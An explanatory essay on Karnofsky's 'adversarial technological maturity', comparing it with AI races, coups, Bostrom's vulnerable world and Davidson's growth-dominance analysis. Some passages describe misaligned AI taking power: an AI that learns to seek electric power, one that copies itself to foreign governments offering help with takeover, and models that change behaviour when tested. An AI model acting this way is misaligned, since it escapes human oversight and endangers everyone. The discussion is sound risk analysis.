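# Adversarial technological maturity: rival powers with highly advanced technology and the long-run future

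## The argument that this century could decide the long-run future

Adversarial technological maturity is a possible future in which highly advanced technology already exists and rival coalitions compete for lasting influence using AI that obeys them. Holden Karnofsky (2021) introduced the term in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay published that September on his blog, Cold Takes. He ranks several ways the world could move from human control to something very different and places this one second from the bottom.

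Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with good evidence behind them, and later Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that takes more risks. He has since moved to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In August 2025, the Clearer Thinking podcast's *The most important century* listed him as a Member of Technical Staff there, working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and other preparations for highly advanced AI. He wrote the essays before he took that job, but he already had ties to the company's founders. In his summary of the argument, *The "most important century" blog post series*, he thanks his wife, Daniela Amodei, and names Dario Amodei among the people who shaped his thinking. Both co-founded Anthropic.

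The term is hard to understand without the series to which the 2021 essay belongs, Karnofsky's *The Most Important Century*. He thinks there is a good chance that people will develop technologies this century after which humans as we know them are no longer the main force in world events. He also argues that whatever replaces them may then build very stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. He assumes that all persons matter equally whenever they live, and he expects far more of them to live over the coming billions of years than over the next few generations. A reader who gives little weight to people who do not yet exist could accept every forecast in the series and still think that not much follows from them.

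### From automated research to explosive growth

The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for as long as anyone alive can remember. Karnofsky first shows that this cannot go on. At 2 per cent a year, an economy becomes about 3 × 10^70 times larger over 8,200 years, so every atom in the galaxy would have to support several economies the size of today's. Growth therefore has to slow down, collapse or speed up until it meets some physical limit, and he thinks people neglect the possibility that it will speed up.

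He takes it seriously because of a feedback loop. For most of history, on his account, more resources supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more resources. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago with the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families in richer societies. Since then, extra resources have made people richer without adding much to the population, and the pace of new ideas has stopped rising.

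An endnote to the Cold Takes series gives a toy model of the loop at full strength, using an imaginary machine that copies people. The model starts with 100 people who each produce one unit of resources a year. Making one more person takes ten units, and each year's new ideas raise everyone's output by 5 per cent. In the second year there are 110 people, each producing 1.05 units. The population grows by 10 per cent in the first year and 10.5 per cent in the second, and by the fiftieth it more than doubles annually. The numbers eventually became too large for Karnofsky's spreadsheet. When he made the population grow at a fixed rate instead, the same spreadsheet could handle about a thousand years. Higher productivity therefore produces the explosion only if the extra output is used to create more people who have ideas.

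*Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, by Karnofsky, uses the name PASTA (process for automating scientific and technological advancement) for AI that can do essentially all of the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It could be one system or a large collection. He imagines developers training some AIs to write papers or design manufacturing processes, others to judge the results, and "manager" AIs to assign the work. PASTA need not match people at everything, which is why he prefers the term to "artificial general intelligence", but it must be about as good as people at finding cheaper ways to make more PASTA. Once it is, the feedback loop resumes, with AI systems in place of the extra people. Unlike people, these systems can make temporary copies of themselves and run them at different speeds.

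Any estimate of how fast this would go is a guess. In a later essay, *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)*, Karnofsky suggests that AI could produce hundreds of years' worth of scientific and technological progress in a few months. Economic theory partly supports this. Most standard growth models produce explosive growth once machines do all of the research and all of the production of goods. Output in these models becomes infinite in a finite time, though real output would hit physical limits well before that. Karnofsky thinks that automating research alone would be enough, which is a stronger claim.

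Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10 per cent by 2036, about 50 per cent by 2060 and about two in three by 2100. These numbers rely on a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who estimated how much computation it would take to train a model as large as a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it. Karnofsky treats her method as a way to set rough bounds. He says he could sympathise with someone who put the 2060 figure at 25 or 75 per cent, and acknowledges that there is no established field of experts to settle the matter.

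### What the explosion might leave behind

The end point of all this research is what Karnofsky calls a "technologically mature" civilisation, one that can send spacecraft through the galaxy, mine other planets and build long-lasting settlements there powered by starlight. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a stricter definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where a civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and its control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Rival powers could reach Karnofsky's stage with a great deal still to invent, so "maturity" in the name of his scenario need not mean that technology has stopped changing.

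The inhabitants of the settlements might all be digital people, without physical bodies. Karnofsky uses this term in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* for a computer simulation of a particular person that lives in a virtual environment and reacts to everything in it just as that person would. Nobody can make one today, but he thinks it will probably be possible someday, perhaps by simulating human brains in detail. He assumes that digital people would be conscious and should have human rights, and much of the moral importance of his picture depends on that assumption.

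Digital people would differ from us mainly in ways that come from being software. They could copy themselves and perhaps run thousands or millions of times faster than a human brain. A digital person with a hard problem could make several hundred copies, have each try a different approach, then keep the most successful one and copy it. Digital people could live anywhere a computer can run, so settling space would be far easier for them than for creatures who need air and food. Whoever controlled the computer would control everything they experienced. Karnofsky thinks this control could be used to abolish disease and poverty, or could give a ruler nearly unlimited power over his subjects.

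AI systems might become the main actors themselves. In this literature, misaligned AI is AI that pursues objectives its developers did not intend. Developers train modern systems largely by trial and error and understand little of what goes on inside them, so a system can learn something slightly different from what they intended. Karnofsky's example is an AI that gets a positive training signal whenever it advances technology or makes money. Because both tend to bring more electric power under its control, it ends up aiming at electric power directly, and nobody notices the difference until the system has become powerful. He fears that such systems might defeat humanity and then spread through space, pursuing whatever objectives they had acquired. In adversarial technological maturity, by contrast, the AI does what its controllers ask, and the danger comes from what the controllers do to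 one another.

In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, Karnofsky defines lock-in as a situation where key things about a society, such as who holds power or which ideology dominates, become fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. His most vivid example is a ruler who programs a virtual world to return to an earlier state whenever somebody is about to replace him. Karnofsky finds lock-in frightening by default, though he allows that a permanent guarantee of human rights would also count.

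### Two senses of "most important"

Karnofsky uses "the most important century" in two senses and gives them different odds. In the weaker sense, this century is the last chance for humans as we know them to shape the transition to whatever comes next. The first digital people could multiply and work much faster than anyone could follow, so the choice of who they are and what conditions they start in might matter long afterwards. If PASTA arrives this century, he thinks the weaker claim has at least an even chance of being true.

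The stronger sense adds lock-in, meaning that enough of the future would become fixed this century to make it the most important one for all intelligent life in the galaxy. He puts the probability of this at 25 per cent or more, again on the condition that PASTA arrives. If PASTA and transformative AI are treated as roughly the same thing, multiplying these figures by his two-in-three forecast for transformative AI by 2100 gives about one in three for the weaker claim and about one in six for the stronger. He offers all of these numbers as rough indications.

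If lock-in turns out to be impossible, the weaker claim still holds. The handover would still happen, though billions of years of unpredictable history would follow it, and Karnofsky says that most of the spirit of his argument remains. A struggle between technologically mature powers would be worth preventing whether or not lock-in is possible, if only because of the people it could kill. But it could spoil much of the galaxy for good only if something like the stronger claim is true, with either the winner's rule lasting or the struggle itself pushing the future in a lasting direction.

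An obvious objection is that nearly every generation could believe it lives at the hinge of history, and Karnofsky says this kept him sceptical for years. He answers by considering a more sober view, in which civilisation collapses and rises many times and people start to settle the galaxy only 100,000 years from now. On a timeline of the galaxy's whole history, that delay would be too small to see, and anyone alive today would still be among the first of an enormous number of people. I think this answer establishes less than the series needs. It shows that our era is unusual, but he concedes that the slower view is less urgent for the present generation. The case for this century in particular depends on the forecasts about AI and the claim that automated research would speed everything up so much.

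### Whether AI would speed up research that much

Karnofsky regards the claim that AI could fully automate science as the weakest point in his series. In *Weak point in “most important century”: full automation*, he considers AI that can do 99 per cent of the work of science. The remaining 1 per cent could hold back everything else, because the AI might propose experiments that it cannot run, or run them and then have to wait for a regulator.

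How much AI can speed up discovery depends on the share of time taken by steps it cannot hasten, such as waiting for cells to grow. If that share is 1 per cent, discovery can become at most a hundred times faster, however quick the other steps become. If it is 10 per cent, the limit is ten times, and at 50 per cent it is two. A hundredfold acceleration would still be enough for a radically unfamiliar future, but a twofold one probably would not. The definition of PASTA includes speeding up science and technology but does not specify by how much.

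Karnofsky largely accepts the objection. He agrees that his conclusions require extreme automation and admits that he has not shown how AI would get past each bottleneck. He adds that the surveyed experts he cites may have had weaker AI in mind when they gave their dates. His reply is that the automation can be narrow. AI systems that kept improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes could set off explosive growth in energy, materials and computing power, even if medicine or law advanced no faster than before. This seems to me a good reply to the worry about regulators and public distrust of AI, but a weaker one to the worry about physical delays, since factories and probes also take time to build and test.

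Karnofsky expects closer study to support his picture, partly because so few activities would need to be fully automated, and partly because the people he had discussed it with seemed well informed. He concedes that these reasons are less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could automate.

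## What adversarial technological maturity means

Karnofsky describes adversarial technological maturity twice in the same essay, and the two descriptions do not quite match. In the main text of the Cold Takes essay, he imagines digital people, or AI systems that are not misaligned, which can copy themselves without limit and spread through space. Whoever moves and multiplies fastest gains influence over the world, so he thinks there might be intense pressure to hurry. Countries or coalitions might race, fight or do both. His footnote is shorter. There the term means a world in which highly advanced technology already exists, probably because AI helped to develop it, and different coalitions are "vying for influence over the world". Together, and with one condition that he implies without stating, the two descriptions give this list:

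- Highly advanced technology already exists.
- AI systems or digital people can copy themselves and expand through space.
- The AI systems do what their controllers intend.
- Two or more coalitions seek influence over the world.
- No agreement effectively restrains them.

Only the condition about agreements is implied. Karnofsky says countries might prevent this dynamic by planning ahead and negotiating with each other. Negotiating a treaty would prevent adversarial technological maturity only if rivals who keep a treaty are not in that state.

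Karnofsky states the condition about obedient AI only as a bracketed word in the main text, not in the footnote. It still belongs in the definition because he treats misaligned AI as a separate and worse way for the transition to go. It does not apply to every contender, since a coalition might rely on digital people and have no advanced AI. Karnofsky also describes rule by a single digital person "and/or their copies" as though they were one ruler, which assumes that the copies will keep agreeing.

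A peaceful race is enough to meet the definition, since Karnofsky writes that rivals might try to outpace each other "and/or" come to military conflict. The definition also leaves out the pressure to hurry, because that is a forecast of how rivals would behave in such a world. Including it would make the claim that adversarial technological maturity is dangerous partly true by definition, and nobody could argue against the claim by showing, for example, that well-defended rivals would have no reason to rush.

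Karnofsky also does not say in his footnote that the influence must last. Lasting influence matters because it gives the rivals something worth fighting over. A coalition that expected the winner to rule the galaxy for good would have much more reason to attack early than one that expected every victory to wear off within a century. The belief that rule would be permanent is enough to start a war, even if it turns out to be false.

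### The fear that a rival gets there first

Adversarial technological maturity means that rival powers have highly advanced technology. It is easily confused with a simpler idea, that a hostile country gets dangerous technology before anyone else does. This fear is common in American politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper defines as AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans.

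In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) explain the reasoning behind the fear before arguing against it. People who hold it assume that somebody could build AGI soon, and that a country would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else, if it controlled AGI and its competitors did not. They also assume that a nation's security depends on who gets this advantage, and that another country is already racing for it or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the most common worry is that an authoritarian state would use its lead to dominate the world permanently.

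Karnofsky also worries about permanent domination, but that danger and adversarial technological maturity can each occur without the other. If an authoritarian state gets ten years ahead and nobody can resist it, it could dominate without any contest between technologically advanced powers. Adversarial technological maturity could instead arise between two well-governed democracies that develop the same technology in the same month. Each might start copying its AI systems and sending them into space because neither trusts the other to hold back. Karnofsky fears this situation because it rewards haste and aggression, whoever the rivals are.

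In Karnofsky's example, a government gets advanced AI well ahead of everyone else and uses its head start so wisely that the contest never begins. He adds that doing badly in the earlier competition could make the contest more likely. If one coalition gains a lead later, when several already have the technology, it could end the contest by defeating the rest.

Adversarial technological maturity also differs from an arms race to build advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country races to AGI when its main aim in AI development is to get there before others. They think a race needs a definite goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race, and they take the goal here to be a decisive strategic advantage. In adversarial technological maturity, several rivals have the technology and none of them dominates. They also point out that a race could continue after somebody develops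 AGI, so it could lead directly to adversarial technological maturity.

A race to AGI need not lead to adversarial technological maturity. Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), considers other ways it could end. An agreement or an outside force might stop it, one party might win and stop the others, the racers might destroy each other's ability to continue, or the AI itself might win. None of these outcomes leaves several powers with obedient AI still struggling for influence. Today's rivalry, however bitter, does not meet the definition either, because nobody has built AI systems or digital people that can spread through space. A full race may not even have begun. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than AGI.

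Karnofsky foresaw that readers might confuse adversarial technological maturity with what he calls the competition frame, which emphasizes who develops advanced AI first. He says he chose very different terms to keep them apart. The competition frame is a strategy for the period before advanced AI exists, and a government could adopt it to prevent adversarial technological maturity.

### Coups and misaligned AI

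Other writers tend to sort the dangers of AI by what finally goes wrong. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists failure to control powerful AI, misuse by malicious rogue actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in. Adversarial technological maturity is a situation that could lead to war or lock-in, rather than a fifth item on this list. Either outcome could also happen without it.

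A coup by a small group is one such route to lock-in. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include it under the misuse of aligned AI. If AGI gives its controller a decisive strategic advantage, a group or individual who gets hold of it could take over the world and use that power for malevolent ends. As in Karnofsky's scenario, the AI obeys its controllers. But the plotters might face no rival with comparable technology, and the coup might happen inside one government or company. A coup inside one of two rival blocs would only change who ran that bloc, and the contest between the two would continue.

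Adversarial technological maturity and misaligned AI can both involve many contenders, but they differ in whose aims the contenders pursue. Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), points out that many misaligned systems of similar ability could compete and cooperate in complicated ways. He is concerned with whether nearly all humans have permanently lost power, to one system or to many. A galaxy of warring AI empires could therefore be a misaligned-AI catastrophe. It would count as adversarial technological maturity only if the empires were pursuing the aims of the people who controlled them, or of digital people.

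This line blurs if people hand over control gradually. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a takeover in which each AI system does what some person wants, but competition pushes people to rely increasingly on AI until society no longer responds to human control. Two rival blocs might both lose control this way while every system was still following instructions. Karnofsky's definition would fit the early part of this process well, but it is hard to say when it would stop fitting, because he does not specify in the essay how much control the controllers must keep.

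### The vulnerable world

Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Many are self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population,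 or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom's first example is about destructive technology that spreads too widely. Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, was lucky that a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom imagines that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could have begged his colleagues to keep quiet, but others would have made the same discovery. Before long any student could have destroyed a city, and even if hardly anyone wanted to, somebody would have done it. Karnofsky uses this part of the paper in a later Cold Takes overview, where he warns that powerful AI might spread too widely and too quickly. Adversarial technological maturity requires only two coalitions with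 advanced technology, and neither has to want destruction for its own sake.

Besides the spread of weapons, Bostrom describes a vulnerability he calls "safe first strike", in which powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have a strong incentive to do it. He imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track, nuclear weapons were easier to destroy on the ground, and nobody could detect a launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would have survived fairly well, or at least expected to, and the other side would have lost everything. Fear of being attacked first could then have been enough to start a war. Karnofsky similarly writes that coalitions might attack early if they suspect each other of planning permanent rule. If advanced technology favoured the attacker strongly enough, these coalitions would be living in a vulnerable world in Bostrom's sense.

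Even so, each idea covers cases the other doesn't. Bostrom's altered Cold War doesn't require anything that can copy itself or settle space. Conversely, two blocs could race to fill the galaxy without killing anyone. Economic output would soar, so the race would not meet Bostrom's test for devastation, though Karnofsky might still think it had ruined most of the future. Bostrom does mention a stricter version of the hypothesis, about existential catastrophe, which would cover permanent damage to humanity's potential.

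Bostrom and Karnofsky also see different dangers in the remedy. Bostrom argues that making a vulnerable world safe in general would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. Karnofsky's leading example of a bad outcome is permanent rule by one person, which a world government with such powers might bring about. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a reply to Bostrom on the forum LessWrong, argues that empowering a global government probably increases existential risk overall.

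Part of the same post's argument assumes that technological maturity is stable and that only the path to it is dangerous. Karnofsky's scenario contradicts this, since its rivals already have highly advanced technology and are a danger to each other because of it. One could reply that Bostrom counts ideas about coordination as technology, so a truly mature civilisation would know how to make agreements that hold, and the dangerous period would end when it learned how. That reply doesn't address the period before then, and Karnofsky thinks a great deal could be at stake in a short time.

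### Six test cases

*One state wins early and governs well.* By Karnofsky's footnote, this is not adversarial technological maturity, since he gives it as an example of how to prevent it. The good decisions matter as much as the lead, because if the state does nothing with its head start, others may catch up a few years later and the contest may begin after all. Karnofsky does not say how long the lead must last or what the good decisions would be. Offering other countries a fair share of the resources would presumably count. It is less clear whether forcibly stopping them from building advanced AI would, since they might regard that as an act of war.

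*One state wins uncontested and installs a dictatorship.* This is not adversarial technological maturity either, although the dictatorship might be the kind Karnofsky fears. He describes permanent rule by one person as a possible result of the contest, and here there was no contest. In his list of transitions, this case seems to fit only under the final entry, "Other", where he says there are probably many types he has not named. The distinction matters in practice because a treaty between great powers might prevent a contest but would do nothing about a dictator who has no equals.

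The answer changes if the dictatorship was uncontested only at the end. If several coalitions had the technology and the rest gave up when one pulled ahead, the dictatorship is the result of adversarial technological maturity. The same is true if the serious opposition was inside the country and had its own AI. Karnofsky speaks of "people/countries/coalitions" who might suspect and attack each other, so the rivals do not have to be states.

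*Two blocs race for the Sun's energy without violence.* Suppose each bloc launches solar collectors as fast as its factories can make them, aiming to build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors around the Sun that captures much of its energy. Neither attacks the other, but each wants to capture most of the sunlight before the other does, and they have not agreed how to share it. This is adversarial technological maturity because it has everything on the list, and Karnofsky explicitly allows for rivals who only try to outpace each other.

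Adversarial technological maturity would not necessarily be bad, since the blocs might each end up with half the sunlight and use it well. It is also unclear how fierce the competition has to be. In the footnote the coalitions are merely vying for influence, while in the main text they are "furiously" trying to outpace each other. If both blocs respected a rule that each keeps whatever sunlight it reaches first, that rule might itself count as an agreement. But it would not slow them down, so it would not be the kind of agreement that prevents the dynamic.

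*One contender's AI is secretly misaligned.* With only two blocs, this case does not meet the definition. It looks exactly like adversarial technological maturity to everyone involved, but one side's AI is pursuing its own goals. If that AI wins, the result is the misaligned-AI outcome, and Karnofsky says in his later overview that the other issues then seem irrelevant. With three blocs, the case does meet the definition, because the two whose AI obeys them are still full rivals. The misaligned system is a third party that neither has recognised.

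The case is worth taking seriously because rivalry makes it more likely to go undetected. Rendall and colleagues say that current frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. They also quote a suggestion by the researcher Lukas Gloor that an AI could send copies of its source code to foreign governments with little to lose, promising to help them take over the world. A government that accepted would believe it had gained a weapon it could control. Rendall and colleagues add that an aligned AI may not stay aligned, particularly if it has to compete with powerful misaligned ones. A contest that met the definition at the start could therefore stop meeting it partway through without anyone noticing. Karnofsky does not say how to classify such a contest.

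*A treaty is signed and one side cheats.* Whether this counts as adversarial depends on what the cheating achieves. Karnofsky suggests that each country might be allowed a certain number of digital people, limited to a certain region of space. If one country runs a few thousand more than its quota and is caught by inspectors and penalized, the treaty is working despite the violation. If it secretly runs billions of copies to design weapons, the treaty restrains only the other side, and the contest has resumed even if that side does not know it yet.

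It is hard to say which kind of cheating is more likely. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its capabilities are imprecise, which would make cheating easier. They also say that AGI might help monitor arms control agreements and enable countries to make binding commitments. Karnofsky says in his overview that he does not know whether such agreements could be enforced. He does not say how much cheating an agreement could survive before his second-best outcome, negotiation and governance, became his second-worst.

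If the competitors are firms rather than states, and a government can still make them obey the law, their rivalry is ordinary economic competition with better technology. The law constrains the firms as a treaty would constrain states. The overview describes something like this, with companies competing ruthlessly for resources, but under a system of property rights and for the benefit of their investors, who might be ordinary people with money in mutual funds.

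If the firms have grown too powerful for any government to control, there is no good reason to treat them differently from countries. Karnofsky's footnote uses the word "coalitions", which could include a company with its own AI workforce and weapons. The Effective Altruism Forum post *civilizational vulnerabilities*, which summarises Bostrom's paper, also counts influential companies among the "powerful actors" who might be tempted by a safe first strike.

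The harder case lies in between, where the firms obey the law but the law lets them do great damage. Karnofsky worries that the most productive organisations might be those whose workers have no leisure and which use everything they have to acquire more. Bostrom has a category for this kind of harm, in which many actors each have a reason to do something slightly damaging and together they devastate civilisation. His example is a much worse version of global warming. By the conditions listed above, lawful firms would not be in adversarial technological maturity, since an effective agreement restrains them. But the essay doesn't specify whether an agreement has to restrain the pressure to expand or only the violence, and a reader who thinks the pressure is the real problem could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

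## How a small lead could become decisive, and why rivals might strike first

In Karnofsky's scenario, rivals hurry because a head start might be worth so much. In his overview on Cold Takes, he reasons that a country that automates research a few months before anyone else could have technology effectively hundreds of years ahead. He compares this to the time when a few smallish European states took over much of the world.

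Whether a lead of a few months could be decisive depends on how fast the rivals grow and how easily the slower ones can copy the leader. Fast growth also gives a country that expects to fall behind a reason to attack while it still can.

### What a year's lead is worth

If two economies grow in exactly the same way but one starts L years later, and output doubles every T years, the leader is always 2^(L/T) times as large as the follower. Countries have lately doubled their output about every 30 years, so a one-year lead today makes the leader about 2 per cent larger. The same lead would make it twice as large if output doubled every year, and 2^12, or 4,096, times as large if output doubled every month.

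With exponential growth that ratio never changes. It widens if growth itself keeps speeding up, as it would under Karnofsky's feedback loop. A simple equation for this is dY/dt = Y², where Y is the size of the economy. An economy that is twice as large then grows twice as fast in percentage terms. If the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.8, their sizes at time t are 1/(1 − t) and 0.8/(1 − 0.8t):

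| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

The leader's output becomes infinite at t = 1, when the follower's is only 4, so the equation is useful only until growth reaches some limit.

Measured in time, the lead stays constant. The follower reaches the leader's starting size at t = 0.25 and remains 0.25 behind. If both economies had to stop growing at 100, the leader would get there at t = 0.99 and the follower at t = 1.24, and after that they would be equal. The leader would therefore be much larger only for a while, and its lead would be decisive only if it used that time to do something the follower could not undo, such as conquering the follower or taking resources it would have needed.

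### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to real countries in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that works on the arrival of very advanced AI. He asks whether the country that leads in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He leaves aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it, and he warns that the essay is speculative.

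Davidson assumes AI that can do physical as well as mental work, which would restart the feedback loop Karnofsky describes and keep growth accelerating. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth that much. For one country to end up with nearly everything, output would eventually have to double every couple of years. Davidson thinks it could double in weeks once technology gets close to its limits.

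Trade makes this harder than it appears from the table, because countries that trade with each other grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If everyone else formed a bloc without it, and both sides followed the equation above, the bloc could grow a hundredfold while the United States grew by about half, leaving it with about 0.5 per cent of world output. Davidson concludes that a country needs more than half of world output before it can cut itself off and outgrow the rest. Even then, a country with a narrow majority would have to grow a lot to become dominant. One that started with 51 per cent would have about 84 per cent after growing a hundredfold.

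Davidson thinks AI could plausibly give one country more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The American share is already 25 per cent and cannot rise eightfold, so the comparison works only for the ratio of American output to everyone else's, which would go from 1:3 to 8:3. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

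Cutting itself off from trade would hurt any country, since none can make everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on many other steps in different countries. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. That would be a catastrophe today, but a country whose output doubled every week would make up the loss in about eleven days, and its government might accept that temporary loss to gain dominance. Threatening to stop trading might also be enough to get the country favourable terms of trade.

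Davidson takes copying more seriously. The leader has to invent new technology, while everyone else can buy a robot and take it apart. He points out that OpenAI's announcement of o1, an early "reasoning" model, made similar systems much easier to build. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by directing workers in foreign factories. If those factories were in Germany, for example, the new robots would be there too. A government that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block these sales, which Davidson thinks would take a large and well-coordinated effort. This might happen if a small group staged a coup, or if America and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips in order to leave authoritarian countries behind.

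In a comment on Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong, a critic who had worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, replied that people copy technology at human speed. If China were advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, American engineers would still need months to take apart a Chinese product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. The critic added that spying would become harder too, because the important secrets would be held by AI systems in a data centre and no human would know them.

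Davidson answered that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, since a copier has the same problem to solve and more clues. The two then realised that Davidson had been imagining followers with AI nearly as good as the leader's, while the critic had been imagining followers with much worse AI or none. Davidson accepted that after an explosive period of AI progress, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, who also thought four times faster. He called this a much bigger advantage than America had over China in the past 70 years.

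They still disagreed about how fast factories can multiply. Davidson expects software progress to slow eventually, after which the followers would have AI about as good as the leader's. If industry still had years of growth ahead, they could catch up. The critic thinks the leader might own more than half of the world's useful machinery before its six-month lead ran out. He even suggests that a country as small as Israel could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson agrees that this would follow if machinery multiplied fast enough, but doubts that it would double in under three months so soon after the AI breakthrough.

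Whether a single company could come to own more than the rest of the world also depends on how quickly its machinery doubles. In the Forethought essay, Davidson supposes that a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion worth of machinery and has nine months before a competitor catches up. If the machinery doubled every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion worth, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. If it doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion worth. He has since become somewhat more open to the faster rate.

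RAND, an American policy research institute, describes a disagreement over whether an early lead in AGI would last. If AGI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies, rivals will invest and imitate, and the lead will wear away. If it differs from them in certain ways, the leader could entrench its position for good. Recent experience suggests the lead would wear away, since countries now rarely keep a technological advantage for long, according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026). But the inventors and imitators in those cases were all human, so this evidence does not settle what would happen if only one side had automated research.

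Davidson also discusses a reason for the winners to hold back. If each of 100 people controls an equal share of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Because they could be excluded later, people invited into the first bloc might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Davidson doubts that this risk would stop a single country, whose government can prevent half of its economy from breaking away, or a bloc with a strong shared ideology.

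### The race for sunlight

Economic leads fade when growth hits a ceiling, unless the leader has already taken something that others cannot get back. It could do this in space, where there is far more energy to claim, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson imagines a country that has 90 per cent of world output because its technology is far ahead. Other countries would catch up once technology reached its limits, but if the leader had already claimed 90 per cent of the solar system, it would keep that share.

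He is less sure that space could give a country dominance it did not already have. A country with 60 per cent of world output might get only 60 per cent of the new resources, especially if other countries saw this coming and resisted. For space to give it dominance, the first to arrive would have to be able to take nearly everything.

Jordan Stone, who writes about space governance, thinks this could well be true of the Sun. He divides the competition for the long-run future into three stages, over the Earth, then the Sun, then the galaxy. Somebody might first gain control of the Earth through superhuman AI or self-replicating machines. If nobody does, somebody might gain control of the solar system by building a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen either, the competition moves to other stars. Stone guesses that the first stage will settle about 70 per cent of the long-run future, the second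 about 30 per cent, and the third almost none.

He thinks the Sun matters more than other stars because whoever holds it could control access to them. A power that skipped the Sun and set off for Alpha Centauri might need lasers to speed up its spacecraft and slow it down. A rival with a partial Dyson swarm could interfere with those lasers, making the craft overshoot its destination. The rival could also reach many more places. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated that a Dyson swarm could power the launch of small self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach using at most about six hours of the Sun's output. With 500-tonne machines instead of the 30-gram ones they preferred, the launches would take hundreds or thousands of years of output.

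Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated how long the swarm would take to build. They were studying why we see no aliens and assumed that humanity as a whole wanted to settle the universe, so their model contains no rivals. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that dig up the planet and launch the material into space, where other machines turn it into more collectors, which power more digging. The model assumes that a third of the sunlight hitting the collectors becomes useful power, and that a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and processing it and moving it into orbit takes five years.

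On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material removed in the last four years. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes about 55 doublings, or one every seven months on average, so a year's head start would make the leader roughly three times as large as its rival. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the exact assumptions matter less than the feedback loop, because anything that multiplies like this finishes within a few rounds of mining and building.

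Stone has adjusted Armstrong and Sandberg's model to use asteroids instead of Mercury and to include the cost of refining. He expects a full swarm to take between 20 and 60 years to build, but he has not published the calculations and calls the range his subjective opinion. He also says that a thousandth of a swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as the Earth. That figure is a thousand times too high if it refers to the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, of which about 1.7 × 10^17 reach the Earth. At the original model's efficiency of one third, a full swarm would produce about 700 million times what the Earth receives, and a thousandth of one about 700,000 times. This is still billions of times more than humanity uses now, so the correction barely weakens his argument.

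Stone calculates that four years after the feedback loop begins, the first mover's collectors would cover about 80 times their original area, and after five years about 150 times. If the first mover had spent $500 million, a rival who noticed after four years would need $40 billion to catch up, and might not be able to build and launch that many collectors at any price. But the danger in this example depends heavily on nobody noticing sooner. If growth were steady, the area would roughly triple each year, so a rival who noticed after one year would need only $1.5 billion, which many governments could afford.

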